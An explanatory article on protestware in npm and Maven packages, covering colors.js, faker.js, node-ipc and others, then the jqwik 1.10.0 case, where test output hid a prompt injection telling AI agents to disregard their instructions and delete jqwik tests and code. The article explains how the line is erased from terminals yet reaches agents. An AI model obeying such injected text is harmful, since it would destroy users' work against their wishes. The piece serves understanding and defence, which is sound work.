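# What protestware in open source teaches about coding agents that install packages on their own

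## Packages, maintainers and protestware

Most programs consist largely of code from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for reuse, usually as open source. A project's dependencies are the packages it needs, and a registry is the public service that supplies them: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java. npm, the largest, held more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024 (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, *Pinning Is Futile*, 2025). Each package has at least one maintainer, a person with the right to change it and publish new versions. Even a package that thousands of other projects use often has only one volunteer maintainer or a handful of them.

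Some maintainers have used that right to protest. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) describes colors.js, whose maintainer released an update that put programs into an infinite loop, and node-ipc, whose maintainer released versions that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, addressed a protest to coding agents, AI systems that edit code and run commands, including commands that install packages. Releases like these reach strangers' machines through a few ordinary mechanisms, which a single install is enough to show.

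### One install, step by step

A developer writes a file, called package.json in npm, that lists the packages a project uses directly. For each package, the file gives either an exact version or a version range, which accepts any version within stated limits. A program called a package manager reads the file, chooses versions that satisfy it, and downloads them from the registry.

Version ranges depend on a convention for numbering releases. npm asks maintainers to raise the third number for a bug fix (1.4.2 to 1.4.3), the middle number for a new feature that breaks nothing (1.4.2 to 1.5.0), and the first number for a change that may break programs relying on the package (1.4.2 to 2.0.0). A caret before a version accepts that version and any later one that shouldn't break existing code, so ^1.4.0 accepts every ordinary release from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. A tilde is narrower,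 so ~1.4.0 accepts only bug fixes.

Suppose a project uses a made-up package called rowprint, and its package.json sets the version range to ^1.4.0. On Monday, a developer installs the newest release, 1.4.2, runs the tests, and everything works. On Wednesday, rowprint's maintainer publishes 1.4.3. On Thursday, a colleague sets up the same project on a new laptop, and npm installs 1.4.3 because it is the newest version in the range. Nobody on the project has changed a line of code or looked at 1.4.3. The colleague gets whatever the maintainer put in the release, whether that is a fix for a security hole the colleague hasn't heard of or an infinite loop.

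The range depends on the maintainer numbering releases accurately. npm will install 1.4.3 whether it corrects a spelling mistake or wipes a disk, and He and colleagues note that people who publish malicious updates often disguise them as bug-fix releases to spread them as widely as possible. npm writes a caret range by default when a developer adds a package with the usual command.

Rowprint probably needs packages of its own. If it depends on padtext, then padtext is a transitive dependency of the project, meaning one that another dependency brings in. Transitive dependencies usually far outnumber the ones that developers chose. In a sample of 10,000 GitHub repositories, He and colleagues found a median of 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones in the software that went into production. With development tools included, the medians were 23 and 848. Each package's maintainer sets the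 version ranges for that package's dependencies. npm's documentation gives an example in which A needs B and B needs C. If different people maintain A and B, A's maintainer cannot use package.json to refuse a new release of C while B stays the same. Replacing ^1.4.0 with an exact 1.4.2 in the project's own file would therefore fix the version of rowprint, but the version of padtext could still change.

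A lockfile fixes the version of every package a project depends on, both direct and transitive. The package manager writes this file after working out the versions. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, the file records each package's exact version, the address it came from, a checksum (a short fingerprint of the downloaded file), and whether the package has an install script. Developers are supposed to store the lockfile with the project's code so that everyone who installs the project gets the same packages.

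Whether the colleague on Thursday gets version 1.4.3 now depends on the installation method. The rules below follow npm's documentation and assume a fresh copy of the project.

| What happens on Thursday | Version of rowprint |
|---|---|
| The project has no lockfile | 1.4.3 |
| The project has Monday's lockfile; the colleague runs `npm install` | 1.4.2 |
| The project has Monday's lockfile; the colleague runs `npm ci` | 1.4.2, or an error if the lockfile and package.json disagree |
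| Someone deletes the lockfile and has npm write a new one | 1.4.3 |
| Someone asks for `rowprint@latest` | 1.4.3 |

A lockfile keeps out 1.4.3 only until somebody updates it, because the ranges in package.json still allow that version. The checksum confirms that the file on the colleague's laptop is the one the lockfile recorded, but it doesn't check what the code does. A lockfile also works only for the top-level project. Rowprint's maintainer may keep one for developing rowprint, but npm ignores it when it installs rowprint for somebody else.

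Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, found that 81.4% of 4,859 active open-source projects stored a lockfile with their code. The share ranged from 99.7% for Go projects to 0.9% for projects that use Gradle, a build tool for Java that writes a lockfile only on request. The low Gradle figure is less alarming because Java projects commonly name exact versions anyway. Some package managers also offer a cooldown, a rule that refuses any version published less than a set time ago.

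Code from a package can run at two points after download. The first is during installation, when the package manager runs the package's install script. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes routine, legitimate uses for these scripts, such as compiling a component for the user's machine or setting a configuration value. But an install script runs before anyone has used the package, and for years npm ran such scripts automatically, with all the permissions of the user who entered the command. Developers surveyed in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) named this as a concern.

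That default has changed. In June, GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm would stop running the install scripts of dependencies unless the project had approved them by name. Version 12 came out the next month. The change is an improvement, but only a partial one, because few packages ever had install scripts. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an earlier count of 2.2%.

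Package code can also run later, when the project loads the package and calls its functions, which is the reason for installing it. At that stage the package can ordinarily read files, open network connections and read environment variables, where many developers keep passwords and access keys. npm 12 does not change this. The loop in colors.js ran inside the applications that used the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

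### Sabotage, takeover and accident

Protestware is software that its maintainer changes as a protest, whether by adding a message, making it fail or causing damage. In *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware*, Cheong, Kula and Treude (2023) divide it into a malignant form, which intentionally damages or takes control of a user's device without consent, and a benign form, which raises awareness and harms nobody. The protest can appear in the documentation, the messages a program prints, the code that runs on a user's machine, or changes to the program's output. For instance, a maintainer of modules for setting up Amazon's cloud services added a statement about Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the license file.

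Cheong and colleagues use "protestware" only for political protest, excluding cases where maintainers sabotage their work for personal or economic reasons. Kula and Treude include both colors.js and node-ipc, although the colors.js maintainer was protesting about companies that used his work without paying. The wider definition suits anyone deciding what to install, since an infinite loop does the same damage whatever the maintainer's grievance.

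Two other kinds of trouble arrive by the same route, and it is easy to run them together with sabotage.

When a vulnerability is accidental, the maintainer meant to publish good code, and harm follows only if somebody finds the flaw and exploits it, which for many flaws is hard. The fix is a newer version, and version ranges are designed to pick it up, so a project that accepts ^1.4.0 gets the repaired 1.4.3 at its next fresh install. With sabotage, the newer version is the harmful one and the fix is to use an older one, so updating promptly, which protects a project from vulnerabilities, exposes it to a maintainer's protest. He and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between competing security priorities, and no version range avoids it.

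In an account takeover, an outsider gains access to a maintainer's account and publishes a bad version of a package. The harm is deliberate, as it is with sabotage, but the publisher is an impostor, so stricter identity checks make sense. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces one. Some maintainers publish automatically with access tokens that skip two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond a password. From about January 2027, these tokens will no longer be able to publish a package directly. Any version submitted with one will be held until a human approves the release with a second factor.

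That should be a serious obstacle to a thief with a stolen token, but the maintainer of colors.js would have approved the release himself. He had the right to publish, used his own account and followed the registry's procedure, and an identity check would have correctly confirmed who he was. Protestware differs from the other two in that nobody has broken in or made a mistake, so the fault can only be in what the code does.

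The standard terms tend to hide that a maintainer added the protest code on purpose. He et al. give node-ipc as an example of a component "compromised by an attacker", which is fair from the point of view of a project that installed it, but suggests an intruder. GitHub declared the same release a critical vulnerability and listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws. The listing was useful because security tools check that catalogue, but "vulnerability" suggests a mistake. Someone who took either term literally would respond with stronger login rules or faster updates. Neither would have kept node-ipc out, and faster updates would have brought it in sooner.

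In the first hours after a harmful release, such as one that deletes files, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the maintainer published it or someone stole the account. Either way, the right response is to get rid of that version. Once a maintainer has recovered a stolen account, the project can rely on them again, but a maintainer who sabotaged the package may still control it and be able to publish again. Respondents in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* mentioned maintainers who add malicious code on purpose, and others who mean no harm but are still a risk, including "drunk, or crazy package maintainers".

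### What changes when an agent runs the install

Until recently, developers and update bots brought new packages and versions into a project. A developer decided that the project needed a package, chose one and ran the install command. An update bot such as Dependabot or Renovate could then keep the version current. These bots run on a schedule, check only the dependencies already in the project's shared code, and propose newer versions, which somebody merges unless the project has automated that step too.

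A coding agent can choose a package and install it in quick succession. In *YUL*, a study of the versions that agents pick, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) describe what happens when a developer asks an agent for a feature. The agent plans the feature, decides whether a package would help, adds the package and a version to the project's files, and immediately builds and runs code that uses it. The developer may never have mentioned a package. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) places this change on a scale of autonomy that starts at level 0. Up to level 2, a developer must still choose to install what the AI system suggests. From level 3, the agent may edit the list of dependencies and run the install itself.

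Most agent work doesn't add a package. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of the pull requests they examined (proposed changes that others can review before they enter the project). The volume of dependency changes is still large. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 additions, removals and updates of dependencies in 33,596 pull requests by agents. Neither figure includes packages that an agent installs while working but does not keep.

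A person who reviews an agent's pull request sees the new line in package.json only after the agent has installed the package and probably run it, on a machine that may hold the developer's files and credentials. The review can still keep a bad release out of the finished product, but it comes too late to protect the machine the agent was working on. An agent stuck on a broken build may also delete the lockfile and generate a new one, which in the rowprint example brings in 1.4.3 though nobody asked for it.

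Developers used to decide whether to trust a package, often without much thought. That decision now falls to software or to whoever configures it. People commonly trust a package because it is popular, because it has worked for years, or because they know who publishes it. Those are decent reasons to believe that a package is genuine and competently made, but colors.js and node-ipc would have met all of them the day before their maintainers sabotaged them. Kula and Treude observe that trust in a library, usually understood as trust that its code is correct and secure, also depends on the maintainer, and a maintainer can change their mind between one version and the next. What should count as grounds for trust when the rightful publisher may be the source of the harm?

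## How maintainers sabotaged colors.js, faker.js and node-ipc

Marak Squires maintained two small, widely used JavaScript packages. colors.js (colors on npm) prints coloured text in a terminal, and faker.js (faker on npm) generates names, addresses and other test data. By January 2022 colors had 3.3 billion downloads and faker 272 million, according to *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer* from Sonatype, which sells security tools for open source. Squires's project had not released a new version of colors since September 2019, so its recent history showed no sign of trouble.

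Squires had given a warning, though. In November 2020 he wrote on GitHub that he would no longer support big companies with his "free work", and that businesses should either pay him a six-figure salary or fork his projects (copy them and develop the copies themselves). *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker* (Ben Josef, 2022) also describes a blog post in which Squires recounted his failed attempts to earn money from faker and wrote that he had "bills to pay". Anyone who followed Squires could have read his complaint fourteen months before he acted on it, but a developer who had colors only because another package needed it would have had no reason to know his name.

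Pay is the best-supported motive, but Squires never quite confirmed it, and he gave no definite answer when Sonatype's reporter asked him. He didn't mention money on the new front page he wrote for faker. Instead, he asked what had really happened to Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who died in 2013 while facing federal charges.

### An empty faker

Squires began with faker. *Dev corrupts NPM libs 'colors' and 'faker' breaking thousands of apps* (corbet, 2022) reports that he deleted its code and development history from GitHub with a force push, a command that replaces a project's stored history with a new one. A single change labelled "endgame" remained. On npm he published version 6.6.6, which contained no working code, so a test that installed it and asked for an invented name would fail.

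Ben Josef dates this to 5 January 2022, while npm's *community-faker*, the page of a replacement package, puts the deletion "around 4th Jan". Both can be right because of time zones. According to DepScope's *faker*, a page that collects registry data, the package's record last changed at 01:38 UTC on 5 January, which was still the evening of 4 January in the United States. The newest version in that record is 6.6.6, so Squires must have published it by then.

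faker had about 2 million downloads a week, and OSV's *GSD-2022-1000008*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, counts 2,571 packages that depended on it. The version number probably spared many of them. Sonatype recommended going back to 5.5.3, and a project with the usual caret range, ^5.5.3, would never have moved on to 6.6.6. The empty package went to people who asked for the newest version or whose range had no upper limit.

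In 2026 DepScope still lists 6.6.6, the empty release, as the current version of faker. It also reports about 1.1 million faker downloads a week, but that count covers every version, so we can't tell from it how many people receive the empty one. A developer or coding agent that installs faker from npm without naming a version will get the empty release.

### An endless loop in colors

Three days later Squires sabotaged colors, and this time the damage spread much further. He published three bad versions. VersionEye's *NodeJS/colors/1.4.2*, a page from a service that tracks releases, lists them in this order:

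- 1.4.44-liberty-2 at 04:24 on 8 January
- 1.4.1 at 19:22 on the same day
- 1.4.2 at 19:35 on 9 January

Accounts disagree about whether the sabotage started on 7 or 8 January. Ben Josef gives the 8th, while GitHub Advisory Database's *Infinite loop causing Denial of Service in colors* (2022) puts the release of the three versions between the 7th and the 9th. VersionEye doesn't name a time zone, but if its times are in UTC, the first release came out late on the evening of 7 January in the United States. GitHub's *Zalgo issue with v1.4.44-liberty-2 release*, the discussion thread that Squires opened about his own sabotage, gives some support for that reading. A commenter there gives the thread's date as 7 January, so that version already existed while it was still the 7th in the commenter's time zone. The first release therefore came out on 7 January in American time and 8 January in UTC.

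A program that loaded one of these versions printed the word LIBERTY several times, along with an American flag, and then garbled characters in an endless loop. The loop started as soon as the program loaded the package, before it had used any of the package's functions. Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, normally runs a program's code in a single sequence, so the loop blocked the rest of the program. A web server would stop answering requests, and a command-line tool would fill the screen until somebody killed it. The code didn't delete or steal anything, and going back to version 1.4.0 fixed the problem.

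The version numbers affected which projects received each release. npm treats a version with a suffix such as "-liberty-2" as a pre-release, which an ordinary range like ^1.4.0 doesn't accept. Somebody who asked for the latest version could receive the first release, but most projects with a range could not. Version 1.4.1, released fifteen hours later, was numbered as a routine bug fix, which those ranges accept, so it could reach projects whose developers had done nothing. Squires may not have planned it that way.

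By the time Ben Josef wrote on 9 January, npm had counted 95,397 downloads of version 1.4.1. The package had more than 20 million downloads a week across all versions, so this was about a thirtieth of an average day's total. Lockfiles and exact version numbers probably kept many installs on older versions, although a quiet weekend and any delay in npm's counting would also lower the figure. Downloads also don't correspond to people, since automated build systems fetch the same packages repeatedly. *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such incidents, puts the scale at "large but unknown", which seems fair.

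The projects that broke are better documented. Sonatype names Facebook's testing tool Jest, the Node.js Open CLI Framework, and Amazon's aws-cdk, a tool for setting up cloud services from code. aws-cdk alone had about 2 million downloads a week. Developers on these projects at first suspected an account takeover, a sensible guess because outsiders had hijacked several popular npm packages in the months before.

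Some projects used colors only because another package depended on it. erezrokah's *fix* (2022), a change to the command-line tool of the web-hosting company Netlify, includes a printout of the dependency chain. The tool used node-version-alias, which depended on all-node-versions, which depended on fetch-node-website, which depended on cli-progress, which depended on colors. Because Netlify's own package.json didn't list colors, its developers had to add it as a direct dependency, at exactly 1.4.0, so that package managers would use the working version throughout.

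Squires meanwhile kept up a joke, announcing that a "zalgo bug" had come to light (Zalgo is text buried under stray accent marks) and promising a fix. When users asked him to restore the previous version, he replied that he would rather solve the actual problem than go back in time. He then said he had to make soup for a church service and suggested that other maintainers might help. One developer replied that he couldn't because Squires had removed him from the project. OSV's *CVE-2021-23567* (2022) also records that other maintainers appear to have lost control of the package.

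Ben Josef gives the common advice to choose packages with proper governance, "such as multiple contributors". Having more contributors does make it more likely that somebody will notice a problem. But colors had other contributors, 44 of them by one commenter's count, and they couldn't stop Squires or undo his changes. The number of contributors matters less here than whether one of them can shut out the rest.

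The developer whom Squires had removed also made the strongest objection to the protest, that it hurt other open-source developers more than the large companies it was aimed at. In *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified 684 posts about colors and es5-ext, a milder case from the same year. Of these, 21% opposed the protests, 11% supported them and 68% took no clear position.

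### node-ipc and the overwritten files

The columnist who writes Hackaday's *This Week In Security* believes he coined the word "protestware" while covering Squires that January. Two months later, after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, he needed the word again for node-ipc, a package that lets running programs exchange messages. Brandon Nozaki Miller, who publishes as RIAEvangelist, maintained the package, which had slightly more than a million downloads a week.

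Miller's new version, 10.1.1, contained code that ran shortly after a program loaded the package. On some runs, chosen at random, the code did nothing. On the others, it used an online service to look up the country of the computer's IP address. If that was Russia or Belarus, it went through the folders on the disk and replaced the contents of every file it could with a heart emoji. Miller had encoded the country names and folder paths so that people skimming the code wouldn't notice them. The package's README didn't mention the change.

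Snyk, the security company that also published Ben Josef's account, compares the releases in its *Alert* (2022). Version 10.1.2 came out about ten hours after 10.1.1 and changed almost nothing except the version number. Snyk suggests that Miller may have wanted to trigger automatic updates. Version 10.1.3, released about five hours after 10.1.2, no longer contained the destructive code.

Snyk dates 10.1.1 to 7 March, while Anvilogic's *Protestware* (2022) dates both destructive versions to 8 March. Snyk gives exact times only for some later releases, but the earlier times can be estimated from them. Version 11.0.0 came out at 17:25 UTC on 8 March, less than four hours after 10.1.3. Subtracting the gaps between the earlier releases puts 10.1.2 on the morning of 8 March and 10.1.1 late on the evening of 7 March. Anvilogic's date is therefore right for 10.1.2, but right for 10.1.1 only in time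 zones far enough ahead of UTC. The table gives the whole sequence in UTC, and its first three times are estimates.

| Release | Published in March 2022 (UTC) | What Miller changed |
|---|---|---|
| node-ipc 10.1.1 | 7 March, late evening | Added the code that overwrites files |
| node-ipc 10.1.2 | 8 March, morning | Only the version number |
| node-ipc 10.1.3 | 8 March, early afternoon | Removed that code |
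| peacenotwar | 8 March, 16:00 | A new package that leaves a message |
| node-ipc 11.0.0 | 8 March, 17:25 | Added peacenotwar as a dependency |
| node-ipc 9.2.2 and 11.1.0 | 15 March, 16:49 and 17:40 | Added peacenotwar to the 9.x series; updated it in 11.x |

Nobody seems to know how many people lost files. Snyk confirmed from public reports that the two versions had reached some projects, and CNCF's *npm Library ‘node-ipc’ Sabotaged with npm Library ‘peacenotwar’ in Protest* describes the number of affected users as "medium but unknown". To lose anything, a person had to install one of those versions within a period of about fifteen hours, run a program that used it from a Russian or Belarusian address, and be selected at random by the code. These conditions must have kept the number down. Miller had no way of knowing whether the people whose files were overwritten with hearts supported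 the war.

### How peacenotwar reached Vue

Miller's second attempt was milder. His new package, peacenotwar, put a text file called WITH-LOVE-FROM-AMERICA.txt on users' desktops everywhere, not only in Russia. Checkmarx's *Protestware, Politics, and Open-Source Software* reports that the file contained a statement in five languages: English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Miller called the package a "non-destructive example of why controlling your node modules is important", using "modules" to mean packages.

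He gave users a fair chance to decline version 11.0.0. The README announced the new dependency, and projects with a caret range on version 10 would not receive it automatically. Trend Micro's *How Shady Code Commits Compromise the Security of the Open-Source Ecosystem* appears to attribute more than a million downloads in the first three weeks of March to this release. That is hard to reconcile with Snyk's finding that peacenotwar, which anyone installing 11.0.0 would also have downloaded, had virtually no downloads before 15 March. The figure may well cover all versions of node-ipc.

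On 15 March Miller added peacenotwar to the older 9.x series too, which many more projects relied on. This time he numbered the release as a bug fix, 9.2.2. He also changed the licence and added a dependency on any version of colors, which Checkmarx interpreted as a playful reference to Squires.

Vue CLI, the command-line tool for the popular web framework Vue.js, was one of the projects that used the 9.x series of node-ipc. It depended on two packages, @vue/cli-ui and @vue/cli-shared-utils, which accepted node-ipc at ^9.2.1 and ^9.1.1 respectively. Both ranges allow 9.2.2. A developer who installed Vue CLI that evening therefore got node-ipc through @vue/cli-ui, and with it peacenotwar, which left a strange file on the desktop even though Vue's maintainers had changed nothing.

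Vue CLI users received the message but not the file-wiping code. NVD's *CVE-2022-23812 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists that code only in node-ipc 10.1.1 and 10.1.2, and Vue CLI's version ranges could not accept any version 10. Several reports overstated the harm. Krebs on Security (2022) wrote that Vue CLI users had discovered a component designed to wipe all files on Russian and Belarusian systems. PortSwigger's *GUI-rilla warfare* attached the critical vulnerability listing for the destructive code to peacenotwar. Trend Micro names the Vue.js framework itself among the affected software and mentions well-known websites built with it, but the affected part was Vue CLI, which runs on developers' machines and not on those of website visitors.

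The message reached people who weren't JavaScript developers. Unity, which makes a widely used video game engine, had shipped software containing node-ipc 9.2.2, and some of its users found the file on their desktops. They had installed a finished application, so they hadn't selected the node-ipc version through a lockfile or version range of their own. Unity released a corrected version on 16 March.

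Both maintainers could have sabotaged more packages. Ben Josef counted about 170 other npm packages that Squires was involved in, and Snyk counted more than 40 that Miller maintained, four of them with roughly a million downloads a week each. Snyk found no similar code in Miller's other packages, but a project that removed node-ipc after March 2022 might still have been trusting Miller if it used one of them.

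node-ipc was in trouble again in May 2026, but for a different reason. Three new versions, all published on 14 May, stole credentials. Snyk considers this apparently separate from the 2022 protest, so it doesn't belong among the cases here, though the package's name will now turn up in searches for both.

### Messages and withdrawals

Most maintainers who protested against the war did nothing like this. The Open Source Initiative's *Open source ‘protestware’ harms Open Source* noted at the time that most protestware just displays a message, which the organisation considered a non-violent and potentially effective form of protest.

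es5-ext is the best-studied example. This package of additions to the JavaScript language had nearly 13 million downloads a week when, on 8 March 2022, its maintainer added a "Call for peace". An install script compared the computer's time zone with a list of Russian ones and printed the message if it found a match. The maintainer explained that the war affected him directly and that he wanted Russians to look for reliable news, since their official media wouldn't provide it. A time zone is a rough guide to who is reading. The list that Fan and colleagues reproduce includes Simferopol, in occupied Crimea, so some Ukrainians would have received an appeal meant for Russians. The package went on working as before. Under npm 12's default settings, most people would no longer see the message.

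In March 2022, event-source-polyfill, a package that helps web pages receive live updates, added a protest message to the pages themselves. Visitors with a Russian time zone saw it about fifteen seconds after a page loaded. These visitors had not installed anything, and the site's developers probably didn't know the message was there. styled-components, a package for designing web pages, instead showed Russian users a message about the war when they installed the package.

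sweetalert2, which displays pop-up boxes on web pages, went further. Its maintainer added code for visitors whose browser was set to Russian and who were on a site with a Russian or Belarusian address. If at least three days had passed since such a visitor first came to the site, the code stopped the page from responding to the mouse and played the Ukrainian national anthem. In 2025 security researchers found the same code in other packages that had copied parts of sweetalert2, possibly without their maintainers noticing it. A protest can evidently outlast the moment that prompted it and spread to projects whose maintainers never joined in. The next large case, in May 2026, was jqwik, whose maintainer wrote for coding agents instead of people in a particular country.

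Maintainers had earlier protested by withdrawing their packages, which requires no new code. In March 2016 npm's owners gave the package name "kik" to the messaging company Kik against the wishes of Azer Koçulu, the programmer who had been using it. Koçulu responded by deleting all his packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, only added characters to the start of a piece of text, but thousands of projects depended on it, including the widely used tools Babel and React. Until npm restored it about two hours later, developers could not install or build those projects, though programs that were already running kept working. In September 2019 Seth Vargo withdrew chef-sugar, a Ruby package for use with the server-management software Chef, after learning that the company behind Chef had a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Some of Chef's customers had outages as a result.

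Withdrawals are not protestware in the strict sense, because nobody receives altered software. They belong beside it because the maintainer uses the same right over the package, and because a lockfile helps less than one might expect. A lockfile can specify the exact version of left-pad to install, but npm can't fetch that version if it is no longer available.

### Effect, trigger and route

The term "protestware" covers both packages that leave a text file on the desktop and packages that overwrite files across a disk, so it isn't much help in judging risk. It is more useful to ask what a release does, what triggers it, and how it gets into a project.

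The trigger matters as much as the effect because it determines who notices the sabotage. Anyone who installed colors 1.4.1 found out at once. A developer who installed node-ipc 10.1.1 in Ohio and ran a project's tests would probably have seen them all pass, and so would a coding agent doing the same on a server there. Even a developer in Moscow would have missed the sweetalert2 code if they had opened the page once and moved on.

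In the table, "either" means that the release could arrive as a direct or a transitive dependency.

| Case | Effect | Trigger | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad (2016) | Withdrawal | Everyone | Either |
| chef-sugar (2019) | Withdrawal | Everyone | Either |
| faker 6.6.6 (2022) | Failure | Everyone | Either |
| colors 1.4.1, 1.4.2 and 1.4.44-liberty-2 (2022) | Failure | Everyone | Either; transitive for Netlify's tool |
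| node-ipc 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 (2022) | Damage | Place (internet address) and chance | Either, but not through Vue CLI |
| node-ipc 9.2.2 (2022) | Message | Everyone | Transitive for Vue CLI users; inside a finished application for Unity's |
| es5-ext (2022) | Message | Place (time zone) | Either |
| event-source-polyfill (2022) | Message | Place (time zone) and a short delay | Either; shown to website visitors |
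| styled-components (2022) | Message | Russian users | Either |
| sweetalert2 (reports up to 2025) | Failure of the page, with an anthem | Language, site address and a delay of days | Either, and through copied code; affects website visitors |

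## jqwik, a protest addressed to coding agents

jqwik is a testing library for Java that Johannes Link, a German developer, maintains on his own. In an ordinary test, a developer picks an input and states the result the program should give. With jqwik, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and the library tries many inputs, 1,000 by default, to find one that breaks it. jqwik's user guide uses the example that no whole number has an absolute value below zero. That sounds safe, but in Java the smallest whole number is an exception.

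On 25 May 2026, Link published jqwik 1.10.0 on Maven Central. Whenever this version ran a project's tests, it printed a line telling AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It then printed control codes that made a terminal erase the line. The line was a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) calls this the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection against the people who depend on a package.

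### How a test library's output reaches an agent

When a developer runs tests in a terminal, the terminal displays the text that the test library prints and carries out any control codes in it, such as those that change the colour or clear a line. With a coding agent, the software around the AI model runs the test command, collects everything it prints and adds it to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before deciding what to do next. An agent asked to fix a bug needs this output, because jqwik prints the error and the input that caused it when a test fails.

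Link's line vanished from interactive terminals but remained in the output that agents collect, because software that only records output doesn't erase anything when it meets a code for clearing a line. Snyk notes that the line also remained in the logs of automated build systems such as Jenkins and GitHub Actions, and in the test panels of code editors. People could read it there or in the source code, where Link had given the relevant function a name that means "print message for coding agents". But a developer who ran the tests by hand in a terminal would have seen nothing odd, and might then have given the project to an agent without knowing what it would read.

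jqwik itself deleted nothing. Gizmodo's *Dev Says He’s Getting Threats After Leaving a Booby Trap* told readers that the app would delete any project in which it detected AI coding agents, but version 1.10.0 didn't look for agents or touch anybody's files. It printed the same line for everyone. To cause harm, the line had to reach an agent that mistook it for a legitimate instruction and had permission to delete files. The destructive code in node-ipc only had to run. This difference helps explain why security scanners, which look for harmful code, had little to find in jqwik, while provenance checks would have correctly confirmed that the release was Link's.

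Herm-an (2026), a blogger, argues that no design can fix this weakness, because a language model receives everything as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. The premise is largely right, and no label on a test log can guarantee that the model will treat the log only as information. But a model won't necessarily obey whatever it reads. Companies that build agents train their models to give the user's instructions priority over text from tools, and in the one documented encounter with Link's line, the agent did so.

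However, an agent can't ignore every instruction in a package's output, because useful output often contains instructions. An error message may include instructions to supply a missing setting, and a warning about an outdated function may identify its replacement. Good agents regularly act on such advice, but they can treat it as information about the package and check it against the user's request. An instruction to delete a project's tests would fail that check if the user had asked the agent to run them.

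Besides test output, a maintainer's words can reach an agent through the description on a registry page, the README, error messages and comments in the source code. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop any of these, and an agent may read a registry page before it has installed anything.

### Discovery after two days

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, received version 1.10.0 through the update bot Dependabot. On 27 May Batllet reported the line to Link on GitHub.

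Accounts differ on who found the line. Snyk credits a developer who saw it in the logs and decompiled the release, turning the compiled program back into readable code. Gizmodo credits an AI system that flagged it during a routine review of Batllet's code. Batllet's reports largely reconcile the two. The first, sent to Link at 07:33 UTC, described the line and the code that printed it, but didn't say who had noticed it. Nineteen minutes later, Batllet sent the second to Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to this report, Claude Code noticed the line the first time it ran the tests and alerted Batllet before doing anything else. It didn't follow the instruction, and it searched the downloaded packages until it found the source. It also saved a note so that later sessions on the same project would recognise the line. The agent therefore seems to have found the line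 and done at least part of the tracing, and Batllet made the discovery public.

Link had disclosed only part of the change by then. Snyk writes that the release notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour, and Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* calls the changes undocumented. Link described his protest as "openly communicated resistance". The original notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents and warned that its output might confuse them. They didn't mention that the output included an instruction to delete files or that it was erased from terminals. Batllet acknowledged this partial disclosure in a later comment, which a reader reproduced on OSnews. Someone who read the notes carefully would have known to keep agents away, but not what could happen if an agent ran the tests anyway.

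Link listed the change under "Breaking Changes", which would normally call for a new major version, but he raised only the minor version, from 1.9 to 1.10. A project that accepted minor updates automatically would therefore have received the line.

The first report suggested explaining the message in the documentation, letting users switch it off, or replacing it with a harmless instruction that would test agents just as well. Batllet didn't ask Link to remove the message. According to OSnews, Link first wanted to know whether he was talking to a person or a chatbot. Other people joined in, calling the line childish and possibly illegal, and Link told them to go ahead and sue him. He did add a paragraph to jqwik's documentation that quoted the line in full and explained the erasure. The discussion closed a little over five hours after it began.

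### Whether any agent obeyed

Batllet's session with Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, is the only encounter documented in detail. It shows that one agent resisted the line once. On 2 June, Snyk judged that the real impact looked limited. A week later, Link (2026) wrote in *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* that there was no evidence the line had ever worked.

Some websites have nevertheless reported that it did. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* claims that agents obeyed and that developers reported tests disappearing, but it doesn't identify any of those developers. IT Question Answer's *Java Developer Weaponizes Hidden Bot Instructions to Protect Open-Source Project* mentions "deleted test suites" in retelling a story from The Register, a technology news site. That phrase may refer only to the instruction in the line. Herm-an also writes that the trap worked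 and lists Link's post among the sources, although Link says the opposite in that post.

The reports of deletions are probably wrong. A developer who lost tests that week would have had good reason to say so once the story was in the news. A few unreported cases are possible, though, because someone whose agent removed a few files might have restored them from the project's history without learning the cause. Link's wording was a very familiar form of prompt injection, and an agent that would have recognized it might still follow a less obvious instruction.

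### The milder text in 1.10.1

By the afternoon of Friday 29 May, jqwik's release notes advised people to stop using 1.10.0, and Link had published a replacement. Version 1.10.1 prints a different message, which tells AI agents that they must not use the library and should ignore all results from its tests. The message now stays visible in terminals unless the user changes a setting to hide it. According to jqwik's guide, the setting only erases the message from terminals, so agents still receive it, although Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* reports that the setting turns the message off.

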